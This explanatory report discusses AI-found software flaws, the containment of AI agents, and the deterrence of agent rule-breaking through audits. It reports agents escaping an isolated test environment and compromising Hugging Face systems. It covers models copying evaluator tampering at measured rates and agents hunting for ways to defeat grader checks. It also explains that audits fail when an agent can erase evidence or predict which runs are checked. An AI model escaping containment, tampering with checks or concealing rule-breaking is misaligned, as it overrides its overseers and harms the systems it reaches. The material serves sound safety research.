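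Models can also find flaws that nobody knew about. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws that AI had found first (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The flaws had survived for years, according to the commentary site Popular AI (2026, *PHP2Shell*). Such abilities also work against live systems. In the July 2026 incident, according to OpenAI (2026), agents taking an internal security test got out of a highly isolated environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

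Defenders have access to the same models as attackers. Popular AI reports that in the PHP case, AI helped find the flaws and test the repairs. Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the July intrusion. During the review that followed, OpenAI's models found further vulnerabilities in another company's software, and OpenAI reported them.

Finding a flaw early helps only if it is fixed in time. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the PHP flaws before the patches came out. Many website operators took their sites offline as a precaution. PHP patches also have to be installed across a large part of the web, and sites that delay remain exposed.

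A designer protecting an objective component is in a better position than PHP's developers. There may be only one machine to patch, and the designer can choose a small, verified system such as seL4 to reduce the number of flaws. The designer can also have the strongest available model attack the barrier, then fix the flaws it finds before starting the agent. This testing is less reassuring when the agent is itself the strongest available model, because weaker models may miss a flaw that the agent will find. A copy of the agent could do the testing, but the designer would have to trust it to report everything.

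### Agents that know the defence and have time

None of these studies gave a leading model a full description of a well-built defence and weeks to defeat it. An agent that works for a long time on the same computers may be in nearly that position, since it can read documentation, try things and remember what happened. The studies also did not measure how well agents write exploits against programs protected by CFI.

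Knowing which weakness a container has helps some models much more than others. When Marchand and colleagues gave models this information, Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success rate on the hard tasks, while GPT-5 improved only at small token limits.

Testing only a model's first attempt can understate how often it tampers with an evaluator. Hu and colleagues showed models code from a teammate that had learned to tamper with the leaky evaluator. On the first attempt, GPT-5.5 copied the tampering in less than 1 per cent of cases. If that attempt failed and the evaluator returned an error report, the model could revise its code. It then tampered in 14.5 per cent of cases after seeing three examples and 24.9 per cent after seeing ten. These rates aren't exactly comparable with the first-attempt rate, because only tasks that the model had failed reached this stage.

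An agent may also use what it knows about a check to hide from it. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) use economic theory to work out when occasional audits would deter such an agent. Let *g* be what the agent gains from breaking the rules, after the cost of hiding it, *d* the chance that an audit still finds the evidence, and *F* the penalty. If *a* is the share of runs that the designer audits, cheating doesn't pay when

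*a* ≥ *g* / (*d* · *F*)

for every method of concealment open to the agent. Suppose cheating gains 2 points, an audit finds the evidence half the time and the penalty is 40 points. Auditing one run in ten is then enough. A larger penalty would allow even fewer audits. But if the agent can cheaply erase the evidence, *d* falls to zero, and no penalty or number of audits will deter it. The agent must also be unable to find out in advance which runs the designer will audit.

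Gans and Holden also find that under stricter auditing, agents that still break the rules put more effort into concealment, so the designer may catch a smaller share of them. They apply their theory to the July incident. Many of the agents expected the grader to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, and they looked for ways to defeat that check. OpenAI's grader made no such check. The agents expected to be disqualified if caught, which would lose them at most the credit for the task. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. An agent that stopped would have received no credit, so by this reckoning it had nothing to lose by breaking the rules.

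The theory assumes that the agent weighs gains against penalties. A developer can write a penalty of any size into the training objective, but Gans and Holden acknowledge that it may not change how the agent ranks its actions. If training has instead produced a habit of finishing tasks by any available route, as Turner's account suggests, a larger penalty may have no effect until the agent has been caught and trained on the result.
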